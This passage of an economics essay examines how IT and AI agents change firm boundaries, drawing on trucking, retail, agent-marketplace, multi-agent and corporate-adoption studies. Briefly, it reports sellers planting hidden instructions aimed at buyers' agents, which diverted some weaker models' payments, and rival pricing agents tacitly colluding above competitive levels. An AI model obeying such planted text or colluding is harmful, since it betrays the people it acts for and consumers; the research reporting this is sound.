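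Hired carriers are best at finding the next load. Few customers have goods to send in both directions, so a truck often comes back empty unless someone finds it a return load. A carrier owns its trucks and keeps most of the gain from a good match. A company with its own trucks may rely on a broker, who has less reason to search hard because the gain is shared. But because a carrier is independent, it may also waste time looking for rival customers just to improve its bargaining position.

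Baker and Hubbard turn this into a model. For a given amount of service, it implies that hiring a carrier creates more value than owning the truck when

*g* − *θs* > *h*

where *g* is the value of effort spent looking for return loads, *s* is how much service the driver provides, *θ* is how much each unit of service interferes with the search, and *h* is the value of effort spent looking for rival customers. A large *h* counts against hiring because it tempts the carrier to search for bargaining power. The table uses invented values, with *θ* at 1 and *h* at 6.

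| Situation | *g* | *s* | *g* − *θs* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computer | 10 | 3 | 7 | Hire a carrier |
| Trip recorder, so drivers take on more service | 10 | 5 | 5 | Own the truck |
| Management system, which also improves matching | 12 | 5 | 7 | Hire a carrier |

Trip recorders favour ownership because they make it practical to give drivers complicated jobs, and trucks with complicated schedules gain less from a carrier's skill at finding loads. Carriers can install recorders too, so the effect does not come from owners having exclusive use of them.

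### What happened to the trucks

Baker and Hubbard tested the model with US Census surveys of tractor-trailers from 1987, 1992 and 1997. Almost no trucks had an on-board computer in 1987, but 34% had one by 1997. The surveys did not follow individual trucks, so Baker and Hubbard sorted the trucks into 2,773 narrow groups, such as trucks based in New Jersey that carry chemicals long distances in tankers. They then compared changes in computer use with changes in ownership.

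The two devices had opposite effects. Where the share of trucks with trip recorders rose by 20 percentage points more than elsewhere, the share of trucks in companies' own fleets rose by about 2 points more. Switching 20% of trucks from trip recorders to management systems was associated with a shift of about 3 points towards hired carriers. These estimates imply that moving 20% of trucks from no computer to management systems would shift the split about 1 point towards carriers. These are sizeable shifts for an industry where ownership had been so stable that even deregulation had changed the overall split by no more than 2 points.

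The type of cargo provides a stronger test. If trip recorders affect ownership by allowing drivers to do more, they should make no difference where drivers can't help with the cargo. Baker and Hubbard found no effect for raw materials and bulky goods, and a clear move towards company fleets for packaged food and mixed cargo. Any other explanation would have to account for this difference too.

The main weakness is that companies chose which trucks to equip. If a firm's shipments became more regular, that might have led it both to buy its own trucks and to install trip recorders. Baker and Hubbard tried to correct for this by using reasons for buying a computer that should not directly affect who owns the truck. For example, trucks that cross state lines need mileage records for fuel taxes, which a computer makes easier to keep. This method was too imprecise to separate the effects of monitoring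 and matching, but it did confirm that management systems moved work towards hired carriers overall, and did so less where drivers handle cargo.

Company fleets' share of trucks fell by 2.9 percentage points between 1992 and 1997, and Baker and Hubbard attribute about 1 point of this to computers in their main estimates. Better communication reduced integration in trucking, which they contrast with Alfred Chandler's history of nineteenth-century business, where the telegraph made large integrated firms possible. Baker and Hubbard suggest that easier coordination helps markets more because markets are good at using scattered information, as Hayek argued, and that better monitoring helps firms more because firms are good at balancing a worker's incentives across several tasks. They say it is an open question whether this holds outside trucking.

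### Drivers who owned their trucks

Monitoring also affected the smallest firms in the industry, drivers who owned their trucks. Owner-drivers have good reason to look after their trucks, whereas employees may drive fast and take long breaks. But owner-drivers can refuse loads, which makes planning harder. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, argue that on-board computers let carriers get careful driving without giving up control of the truck.

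The share of tractor-trailers driven by their owners fell from 14.6% in 1987 to 10.1% in 1992. Baker and Hubbard estimate that slightly more than a quarter of this fall is linked to computers. They find the clearest effect on long journeys, where drivers have the most freedom to make up time by speeding. For short journeys they estimate the opposite effect, which they attribute to a bias from grouping the trucks.

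This result is a reason for caution about forecasts of many one-person businesses. If customers use independent workers partly because people take more care with their own business, then easier monitoring of employees removes one reason to do so. AI agents may make it easier both for someone to start a firm alone and for a large firm to employ that person.

### Decisions that moved to headquarters

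Information technology can also change who makes decisions without changing who owns what. Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, studied manufacturers in America and Europe. Plant managers had more freedom to decide where software gave them better information about production, but both they and workers had less where internal networks made it easier to communicate with headquarters. Bloom and colleagues' explanation is that people with good information can solve more problems alone, but when asking a superior is easy, it makes sense to pass more problems up.

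Mrs. Fields Cookies took the second path in the 1980s, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe. Software at headquarters forecast how many customers each shop would have, then told the manager when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to give out samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," said co-founder Debbi Fields. This is a clear early case of a head office capturing local knowledge, but it concerns authority within one chain and does not show that the chain took over work from other firms.

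From 1987, a private satellite network gave Walmart's headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, real-time sales figures for every product in every store. As a result, decisions about what each store would stock, and how much, moved from the stores to managers at headquarters. In 1991 Walmart added Retail Link, which generated orders for each store and shared live sales data with suppliers. Sharing the data helped Walmart work more closely with these separate companies.

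### Concentrated industries

Retailing became much more concentrated over the same decades. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Across the American private sector, the average share of an industry's four largest firms has also grown, by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

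Many things besides computers could have caused this, so studies of individual firms are more informative. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, 2023) uses Census data on about 5,000 American firms. Those that invested more in information technology had larger increases in sales, and market concentration also rose. The effects on employment were smaller and less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this "scale without mass" and attribute it to the ease of copying. Once a chain has worked out the best way to run a shop, software lets it run every other shop the same way at little extra cost.

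One reason small firms do not catch up by buying the same software may be that software is only a small part of what a firm needs. Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2020) note in *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* that information technology usually creates value only when a firm also makes investments specific to itself, which they call digital capital. These might include retraining staff or redesigning how stores order stock. A chain with thousands of shops can spread such costs over far more sales than a single shop can.

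### How firms can become narrower and larger

The evidence for outsourcing and the evidence for concentration conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different measures of a firm. Suppose a company has sales of 100 and does 60% of the work behind them itself. Its sales then grow to 300, but it does only 40% of the work. The company has become narrower, because it buys a larger share of what it sells, but its in-house work has doubled from 60 to 120.

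Average firm size can also fall while an industry becomes more concentrated. Suppose ten firms each have sales of 100. Some years later, one firm has sales of 400 and twenty others have 30 each. Total sales are still 1,000, but average sales have fallen from 100 to about 48, and the largest firm's share has risen from 10% to 40%. Studies that find falling average size and studies that find growing market leaders could both be right about such an industry.

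Cheaper outside services may even help the largest firms grow. A chain that had to run its own payroll, cleaning and software departments would need more managers for each new region. If it can buy those services, it can expand by copying only what it does best. None of the studies above tests this link directly, but it would explain why outsourcing and concentration rose together.

The record therefore gives some support to both opposing forecasts about firm size. French firms bought more from outside after broadband arrived, in line with *The Headless Firm*, while American retail moved the way Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect. However, the retail evidence doesn't establish the separate claim that large firms will bring more kinds of work in-house.

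### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Like the management systems in trucks, AI agents can both monitor work and match it with whoever is free to do it. The trucking results suggest that their effect on firm boundaries will differ from task to task. After a storm, a contractor that serves ten insurers can send its assessors wherever claims are heaviest, and agents that match assessors to claims would add to this advantage. But an insurer may also want the person who assesses the damage to comfort the policyholder and arrange repairs. If agents made this mix of tasks easier to supervise, the insurer would have more reason to employ the assessor itself.

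Trip recorders monitored work that was easier to check than most agents' work will be. Speed and time at each stop are simple to measure and show a manager whether a driver behaved well. With a complete log of an agent's steps, the insurer may still be unsure whether the agent decided a claim correctly. Agents may improve monitoring of work that is hard to check by less than the volume of their records suggests.

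Matching also matters less when the worker is software. A truck can be in only one place, so an empty return trip is a loss. An insurer with enough computing power can start another copy of an agent when claims arrive and stop it once the claims are processed. The lesson about matching therefore applies better to the people and equipment that agents coordinate than to the agents themselves.

An agent could also take over the search for loads from dispatchers and brokers, but this need not favour hired carriers. In Baker and Hubbard's model, an agent that can easily find return loads can just as easily find rival customers to use as a threat. If the effort needed for both kinds of search fell by the same proportion, the gap in value between owning and hiring would widen, but the better choice for a given amount of service would stay the same.

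The comparison is weakest where agents replace the people whose behaviour the earlier studies describe. Ownership mattered in trucking because drivers divided their effort between tasks and carriers kept the gains from their own searches. Agents may not need such incentives. At Mrs. Fields, people carried out the software's instructions, and a manager could see when fewer customers came than forecast. If an agent both decides and acts, there may be nobody in a position to notice that a forecast was wrong.

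Any large effects of agents on firms may take time to appear. Firm size fell most two to three years after industries invested in information technology. In trucking, between 1987 and 1992, the opposite effects of the two devices appeared only on long journeys, but they became much clearer over the next five years. Companies can buy a new tool in a week, but they may have to wait for contracts to end and staff to learn new jobs before changing what they make themselves and what they buy.

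## Whether groups of agents work better under one owner or across a market

*The Headless Firm* assumes that agents with different owners can work together cheaply, while the case for larger firms depends on agents with a single owner working together better. Researchers have tested agents in both settings since 2025. Some experiments set buyers' agents against sellers' agents, and others gave a team of agents a shared task.

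### Agents that order dinner

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study agents on both sides of a sale. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 Mexican restaurants. Each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as parking. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, questions their agents, receives offers and pays for one. Another version replaces the restaurants with contractors.

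A purchase is worth something only if it meets every requirement, and its value is then twice the average price of the dishes. Suppose the dishes cost 10 on average and the customer needs parking. A customer who pays 9 at a restaurant with parking gains 20 − 9 = 11. If the restaurant has no parking, the customer loses the 9.

The agents did best when the software gave each one the three most suitable businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then came close to the best possible outcome. With an ordinary word search, the leading companies' models did worse, but still better than a buyer who picked the cheapest matching menu without knowing about amenities. The agents therefore dealt well with sellers but had trouble finding the right ones. That makes whoever runs the search more important, which supports Hydari and Muzaffar's concern about orchestrators.

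When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The first offer they received won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. These agents hardly compared sellers at all, whereas Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to compare many at once. In such a market, a supplier would gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price.

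Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false claims in their descriptions, from invented awards to hidden instructions aimed at the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while some weaker models sent all their payments to the dishonest business. This is a limited test of verification, because the agents could ignore a suspicious claim but had no independent source to check it against. They also did not deal with the same businesses repeatedly, so a dishonest business had no reputation to lose.

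### Bargaining between unequal agents

Anthropic had earlier let its model Claude run a small business in its office, and in December 2025 it tested a market in which Claude agents traded real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees each told an agent what they wanted to sell and buy, then gave it no further help. The agents, with a budget of $100 each, made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

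The market ran four times, once for real and three times for comparison. In two of the runs, each employee's agent was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the $20.05 average price. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect.

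The employees with weaker agents did not notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as other employees rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku, the weaker model. Krier expects users to abandon bad agents, but they will do so only if they can tell that an agent is bad. An insurer could compare its contractor's fees with what other insurers pay, but a firm of three people may have no comparable figures.

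The experiment is good evidence that agents can make search and bargaining easy. It provides less evidence about enforcement, since the traders were colleagues who swapped ordinary belongings in person. It also suggests that ownership matters. When two departments of one company bargain through unequal agents, the company loses nothing on the price, because one department gains what the other loses. But a separate company with the weaker agent is worse off, which gives it a reason to bring the work in-house.

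### Sellers' agents that keep prices high

Agents that bargain well may also learn not to compete. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, in which AI agents for rival sellers set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Each agent can predict that its rival will answer a price cut with another, so neither cuts first. Because the agents don't need to exchange messages, an auditor would have little evidence of collusion to find.

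Even slight collusion could change a make-or-buy decision. In the earlier example where agents cut both coordination costs by 60%, handling claims cost the insurer 112 in-house and 110 through the contractor. If the contractors' agents colluded to raise fees by 3, the insurer would keep the work in-house. An experiment with a few sellers cannot establish how often this would happen, because a real market may attract new sellers when prices rise. Collusion would be more likely if buyers' agents accepted the first offer, since a seller who cut prices would win few extra customers.

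Markets can also fail when everyone uses them at once. The newsletter Knowledge Problem describes a simulation by Alex Imas and a co-author, Krishnan, in which universal use of agents reduced welfare by 88% through congestion. The agents did not develop prices on their own, but most of the gains returned once the researchers introduced a price mechanism. Easy communication is therefore not enough to make a market of agents work, and someone has to design and maintain its rules.

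### Why teams of agents fail

Agents that share a goal do not have to bargain over price, but they still have to work together. In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues studied 1,642 records of agent teams at work, from seven software frameworks. They identified 14 kinds of failure, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) sorts by where in the work a check could catch them:

- The instructions may be poor, so that an agent doesn't know its role or when to stop.
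- Agents may misunderstand or ignore one another when they hand over work.
- Nobody may check the result properly, so that an early mistake reaches the end.

These teams failed at between 41% and 87% of their tasks. The figures don't show that teamwork caused the failures, because a single agent might have failed at the same tasks. The kinds of failure are more informative, and resemble those of a badly run office. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough to prevent these failures, because even capable people fail in a badly designed organisation.

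*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) supports part of that conclusion. It applied the same categories to agents that diagnose faults and found consistently fewer failures with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. But failures of checking remained a strong sign that the whole task would fail.

The way a team is organised also affects which mistakes it makes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from teams of agents that estimated probabilities. When agents criticised one another's answers, one agent abandoned a correct answer to agree with the majority. When they worked in sequence, a later agent made a confident forecast from an earlier agent's weak evidence. These are single cases, but an insurer's claims department could make both mistakes.

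### When adding agents helps

To find out whether teams beat single agents, researchers have to give both the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, kept the instructions, tools and computing budget the same and changed only how the agents worked together.

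| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Extra turns of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | – |
| Independent agents, with their answers simply combined | 37.0% | 58% |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 263% |
| A controller that assigns and checks work | 46.3% | 285% |
| A controller, plus direct talk between agents | 45.2% | 515% |

On average, using a team brought little benefit, but the results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a team with a controller scored 81% higher than a single agent, because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. Each step in the game depended on the one before, so the agents used up their budget discussing work that one of them could have finished in three moves.

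Kim and colleagues also found that teams stopped helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. In their statistical model, the benefit of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *p*

where *p* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit reaches zero when *p* is about 0.17, which corresponds to a score of 45%. The exact figure is uncertain. The 0.040 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the 0.236 loses its significance once the analysis allows for there being only six sets of tasks. But the 45% rule did fit 94% of 16 combinations of model and task, so the general pattern seems sound.

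In the study's best-known figures, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, debating agents 7.8 times and teams with a controller 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. Independent agents failed at 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents.

A calculation confirms that the larger figure cannot be a failure rate. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers a job split among *n* agents, each with an error probability of *p*, where any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent and nobody checks the work, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is never more than *n* × *p*. Four agents can therefore fail at most four times as often as one, not 17 times. If each agent errs 5% of the time, the job fails 18.5% of the time, or 3.7 times as often as with one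 agent.

### A controller is not an owner

A controller decides which agent does which task, while an owner has the right to decide whatever contracts leave open and keeps the profit. The teams with a controller therefore shouldn't be equated with firms, or the debating teams with markets. For example, an insurer's orchestrator could assign claims to agents that belong to three contractors, and an insurer that owned all its agents could let them bid for claims.

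| | One owner | Separate owners |
|---|---|---|
| A controller assigns the work | Kim and colleagues' teams with a controller | An orchestrator that calls outside suppliers |
| Agents bid or bargain | *Economy of Minds* | Project Deal |

*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system in which agents bid for the right to act, pay one another, and gain or lose money depending on their results. Harvard's Kempner Institute tried the system on mathematics, finance, scientific research and hardware design, according to its article *Building an Economy of AI Minds*. The money is virtual, and one company could run the whole market on its own computers.

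Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* reports a direct comparison between planning and competition. Having a leading model manage the others and pass questions to them cost four times as much as letting the models compete for each question, and the results were worse. This supports Hayek's doubts about central planning, but it doesn't necessarily favor small firms, since a large company could hold the same competition internally. Such a company could also change the rules whenever it disliked the winner, which is again the problem of selective intervention.

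None of these experiments tests the main reasons transaction cost theory gives for ownership. The restaurants did not make investments that were useful to only one customer, and the agents in Kim and colleagues' teams had no profits of their own to protect. A better test would give the same job to two groups of identical agents. One group would share a single reward, while agents in the other would earn separate profits, invest in learning a particular partner's needs and be free to withhold what they knew. The difference in results would come closer to measuring what common ownership adds.

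### When every copy makes the same mistake

The shared errors that Hadfield and Koh warn about are correlated, meaning that one is more likely if another occurs. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 copies of an agent decide one claim each, and each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong. The insurer should expect ten wrong decisions on average, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the number will usually lie between 4 and 16. If the claims are alike and all the copies err together, there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of 1,000.

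Correlation also weakens checks. A firm might have several copies judge the same claim and take the majority's answer. The table assumes that each copy is wrong 10% of the time, and that on some share of claims all copies give the same answer, right or wrong. On the rest, their errors are independent.

| Share of claims on which all copies agree automatically | Majority of 3 is wrong | Majority of 11 is wrong |
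|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If eleven copies of an agent make independent errors, they are almost never wrong together. But if the copies all give the same answer on half of the claims, adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below 5%, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Shared errors can do less damage when agents split a job instead of voting on it. The four agents above spoiled the job 18.5% of the time because they made their mistakes on different occasions. If they always erred on the same occasions, they would spoil it only 5% of the time. So a firm may reasonably use copies of one model to do the work, but it needs something else to check that work, such as a different model, a fixed test or a person.

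Agents with different owners may still make the same mistakes. Ten contractors that rent the same model may all misread a policy in the same way, while a single insurer could rent three models and compare their answers. Even models from different developers can share a weakness. In the Microsoft market, every model favoured the first offer. An insurer that wants independent checks therefore needs to know both who owns a supplier and which model it uses.

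Mixing models can also reduce performance. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a controller scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Debating teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. These scores measure average performance, not how often the agents were wrong together, so a mixed team could still be worth using where a shared mistake would be very damaging.

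### A threshold for coordination

If agents became much better at working together, firm sizes could change suddenly. Imas, Koh and Legg, who all work at Google DeepMind, model this idea in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) and summarise it in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026). They separate competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others.

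In their example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which a weak skill pulls down sharply. Coders alone have a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. An equal mix of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI agent that scores 4 in both skills has a competence of 4, however many copies of it are added. It therefore does better than any of these people working alone but worse than the mixed team. This is one reason AI can outperform most individuals without replacing most organisations.

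Coordination determines how large a firm should be. In the example, a firm with *m* workers produces, for each worker,

competence × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

where *c* is the workers' average ability to coordinate. The second term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The third is the net cost of working with more colleagues, as long as *c* is below 1. Output per worker is highest when

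*m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

| Coordination (*c*) | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The formula for a firm's best size does not include the agents' competence, so more skilful agents make a firm more productive without making it larger. They may even shrink it, because a human manager can do more with fewer people. Once *c* reaches 1, each extra worker adds to everyone's output, and only the size of the market limits the firm. A few giant firms could then replace many small ones quite suddenly. If agents became even more competent, those firms would need fewer agents to supply the whole market.

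Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. They think current agents coordinate fairly poorly, and report that OpenAI's researchers have had trouble getting thousands of agents to divide up mathematical problems because the agents tend to end up working separately in training. Imas adds that most benchmarks do not yet measure coordination, so agents could approach the threshold without much warning.

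The example assumes that workers build on one another's efforts only within a firm. If agents from separate firms could do so through shared protocols, a higher *c* would make large groups of agents more productive without giving the firms a reason to merge.

### What better models would change

Several of these results will probably soon be out of date. The Microsoft market and Kim and colleagues' main comparisons used models that are now more than a year old. Resistance to manipulation already differed widely between models, and newer agents may also be better at handling a long list of sellers. A marketplace might be able to correct the preference for first offers without a better model, by holding back all offers for a minute and then showing them together.

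Better models may also make teams less useful. Single agents will pass the 45% mark on more and more tasks, and if the rule holds, splitting those tasks between agents will then stop helping, whether or not the agents share an owner. But teams may still be useful because companies will give agents harder tasks. Kim and colleagues also held the computing budget fixed, whereas a company could spend more on a team if computing became cheap enough.

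Other results depend on the task or on people's interests, so they should last longer. Extra agents, however capable, add little to a job whose steps must be done in order. Copies of a better model will make fewer mistakes but will still tend to make them together. As long as some parties have better agents than others, those parties will have an advantage in bargaining.

The most lasting difference between agents under one owner and agents in a market may be how much information they can safely share. Imas and colleagues point out that copies of one model can pass each other their complete working state, instead of a summary that leaves things out. This is clearly useful under one owner. In a market, an insurer's agent that gave a contractor's agent all its information about a claim would also reveal the highest fee the insurer was willing to pay.

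## What companies have done since generative AI arrived

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are now four years of company data on generative AI. Studies of these data often conclude that firms are growing or shrinking, but they variously measure size by headcount, sales or range of activities, which is how many kinds of work a firm does itself instead of buying from others. An insurer that replaced 400 of its 1,000 employees with AI agents, sold more policies and opened its own repair garages would be smaller by headcount but larger by the other two measures. Transaction cost theory is mainly about the range of activities, but most of the data are about headcount.

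### From freelancers to AI models

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) compares firms' spending on freelancers through online marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, with their spending on OpenAI and Anthropic from 2021 to 2025. The data cover payments by customers of Ramp, an American business payments company where Ryan Stevens is director of applied sciences. The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

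These trends could have separate causes. Stevens therefore compared firms that relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that used them little. If AI replaces freelancers, the heavy users should both cut freelance spending more and raise AI spending more. For each firm and quarter, the model is

share of spending = firm's usual level + general level that quarter + δ × earlier reliance on freelancers

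The first two terms remove lasting differences between firms and changes that affect every firm. δ then measures how much further the share moved at firms with more freelance work to replace. Stevens estimated the model separately for freelancers and for AI.

By the third quarter of 2025, the firms that had relied most on freelancers had cut freelance marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the firms that had relied on them least, and had raised AI's share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that they spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they stopped spending on freelancers, while the group with the next-highest reliance spent 30 cents more. The exact saving is uncertain. Stevens calls it 20- to 25-fold, but 3 cents per dollar implies 33-fold, and the changes in spending shares (0.8 points against 15) imply about 5 cents, or 19-fold.

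The saving may also be smaller than it looks, because the calculation leaves out AI bought from Google or Microsoft and the wages of employees who run the models. The firms that relied most on freelancers had already cut their freelance spending between late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT. Firms selected for unusually high spending at one point also tend to spend less later, as projects end. That tendency would not explain why the same firms adopted AI sooner and spent more on it, so they probably did replace some freelance work with AI.

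### In-house work or a new supplier?

Suppose a company stops paying a freelance copywriter and has an employee produce the same advertisements with an AI model. This can be seen as bringing the work in-house, because the employee now decides what the text should say, prompts the model and corrects the draft, whereas the freelancer delivered finished text. It can also be seen as a change of supplier, because the company still pays an outside company for the writing and doesn't control how the model changes.

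*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* calls a similar mixture in software a hybrid between a firm and a market. A company that builds its own software with AI owns the code and directs the work, but the AI provider sets the price of each step and may see the company's business logic. Payments alone are not enough to decide which reading is better, because they don't show who plans and checks the work.

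If the firms now do the work in-house, Stevens's result points towards firms with a wider range of activities. If they have only changed supplier, their boundaries have not moved. Either way, the result gives little support to the forecast of many small specialists, because the firms spent less on independent freelancers and more with two large AI companies.

### Lawyers have mostly stayed where they were

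Legal work is easier to classify because employment statistics separate lawyers in the legal services industry from those who work for other companies. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, find that 29.0% of privately employed American lawyers worked outside the legal industry in 2024, compared with 28.7% in 2019. All three work for micro1, which produces tests of legal AI.

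Their model explains why cheaper expertise need not bring work in-house. A company needs *q* units of some kind of legal work each year, and an outside firm charges *p* per unit. Doing the work in-house costs *c* per unit, plus a fixed amount *F* for maintaining the necessary knowledge and supervision. If *p* is greater than *c*, the company should do the work itself when

*q* > *F*/(*p* − *c*)

For example, if *F* is 200, *p* is 10 and *c* is 6, a company that reviews more than 50 contracts a year should do it in-house. If AI cuts *F* to 100 and *c* to 4, the threshold falls to about 17 contracts. But outside firms can use AI too, and if they lower their price to 5, the threshold rises to 100.

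Companies seem instead to have moved work between outside firms. In 2025 the largest American law firms increased revenue by 13% with almost no growth in billable hours, while demand grew faster at cheaper firms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the most price-sensitive work leaves expensive firms, which can then charge more for the work that remains and increase their sales even as their share of the work falls. They add that much of this movement began before generative AI.

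Individuals, by contrast, have taken on more legal work themselves. Excluding prisoners' cases, people without a lawyer took part in 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year. The share had previously stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades.

The employment figures may miss some work that companies have brought in-house, because their own lawyers can use AI to do more without extra staff. AI may also not yet be reliable enough for companies to change suppliers on a large scale. In October 2026, the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a test of legal agents.

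### Start-ups built around AI

Data on start-ups give more support to the forecast of smaller firms. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared start-ups built around AI with others from the same industry and years, using data on graduates of the American start-up programme Y Combinator and other venture-backed firms. The AI start-ups were 25% smaller by headcount and their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter. The workforce shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Investors valued both groups about equally, but valuations reflect expectations about the future and are weak evidence of current sales.

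HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the headcount gap was only 12% in the wider sample of venture-backed firms, and that the gap came from building AI into the product, not from giving staff AI tools. For example, ten people at the start-up FazeShift handle invoicing and collections that would normally take a much larger staff. FazeShift resembles the narrow specialists in *The Headless Firm*. But Kim and Koning's results are correlations, and founders who prefer small teams may be more likely to choose AI products.

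Headcount can also make these firms look smaller than they are. Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, notes that AI start-ups spend as much as ever or more, because fees for using AI models are replacing wages.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, studied how existing start-ups responded to ChatGPT. Start-ups whose work overlapped most with what AI can do cut staff within two quarters, mainly in junior roles, but became more productive and raised new funding sooner. Investors also made more but smaller investments, and enough new firms appeared to offset the lost jobs, so total employment stayed about the same.

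### Companies that adopted AI later in life

Most companies existed before generative AI and had to fit it into what they already did. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, combined payment data from Ramp with workforce records from Revelio Labs, where Simon works, for 21,559 American firms. They compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that would adopt it later. Over the two years after adoption, the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee had on average about 10% more staff than they would otherwise have had. The rest showed no significant change.

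Headcount growth at the heavy AI spenders is consistent with Kim and Koning's results, because they compare different firms instead of following the same firm over time. An AI start-up could grow from 11 people to 12 and still be 25% smaller than a rival with 16. AI may not have caused the growth, since firms about to expand may also buy more AI. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, headcount at the heavy spenders already differed significantly from the comparison group's. The gain was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media.

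*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative US Census survey. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer. Only 2% reported that AI had reduced employment. Firms that used AI in more functions performed better commercially but were also more likely to report job cuts, so sales and headcount may move in opposite directions as firms use AI more widely.

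Other research also finds that output can rise without a matching rise in headcount. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) estimates that a standard increase in exposure to AI raises output by 7%. Employment rises by 4% where AI needs people to work with it, but does not change significantly where AI can work alone. These effects began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot explain all of them.

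Executives' explanations for job cuts are weaker evidence. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced it would lay off around half its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI. Critics replied that Block was correcting earlier over-hiring, which the company denied (Fortune, 2026). Whoever is right, the size of the cut does not show whether Block now does fewer kinds of work.

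*Mapping AI into Production* gives better evidence of cause and effect because it reports a randomised experiment on 515 start-ups. Some of them learned how other firms had reorganised around AI, and these found 44% more uses for it than the rest. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili (2026) adds that their revenue rose and their demand for labour did not fall.

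### What counts as using AI

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%, according to Palagashvili. They differ partly because surveys word the question differently. When the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, the share of firms that said yes rose from 10% to 17%.

Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, reviews the data on companies and warns that different measures can lead to different conclusions. A measure may capture the invention of AI or its use, and what firms build themselves or what they outsource. Some measures reflect only what investors believe.

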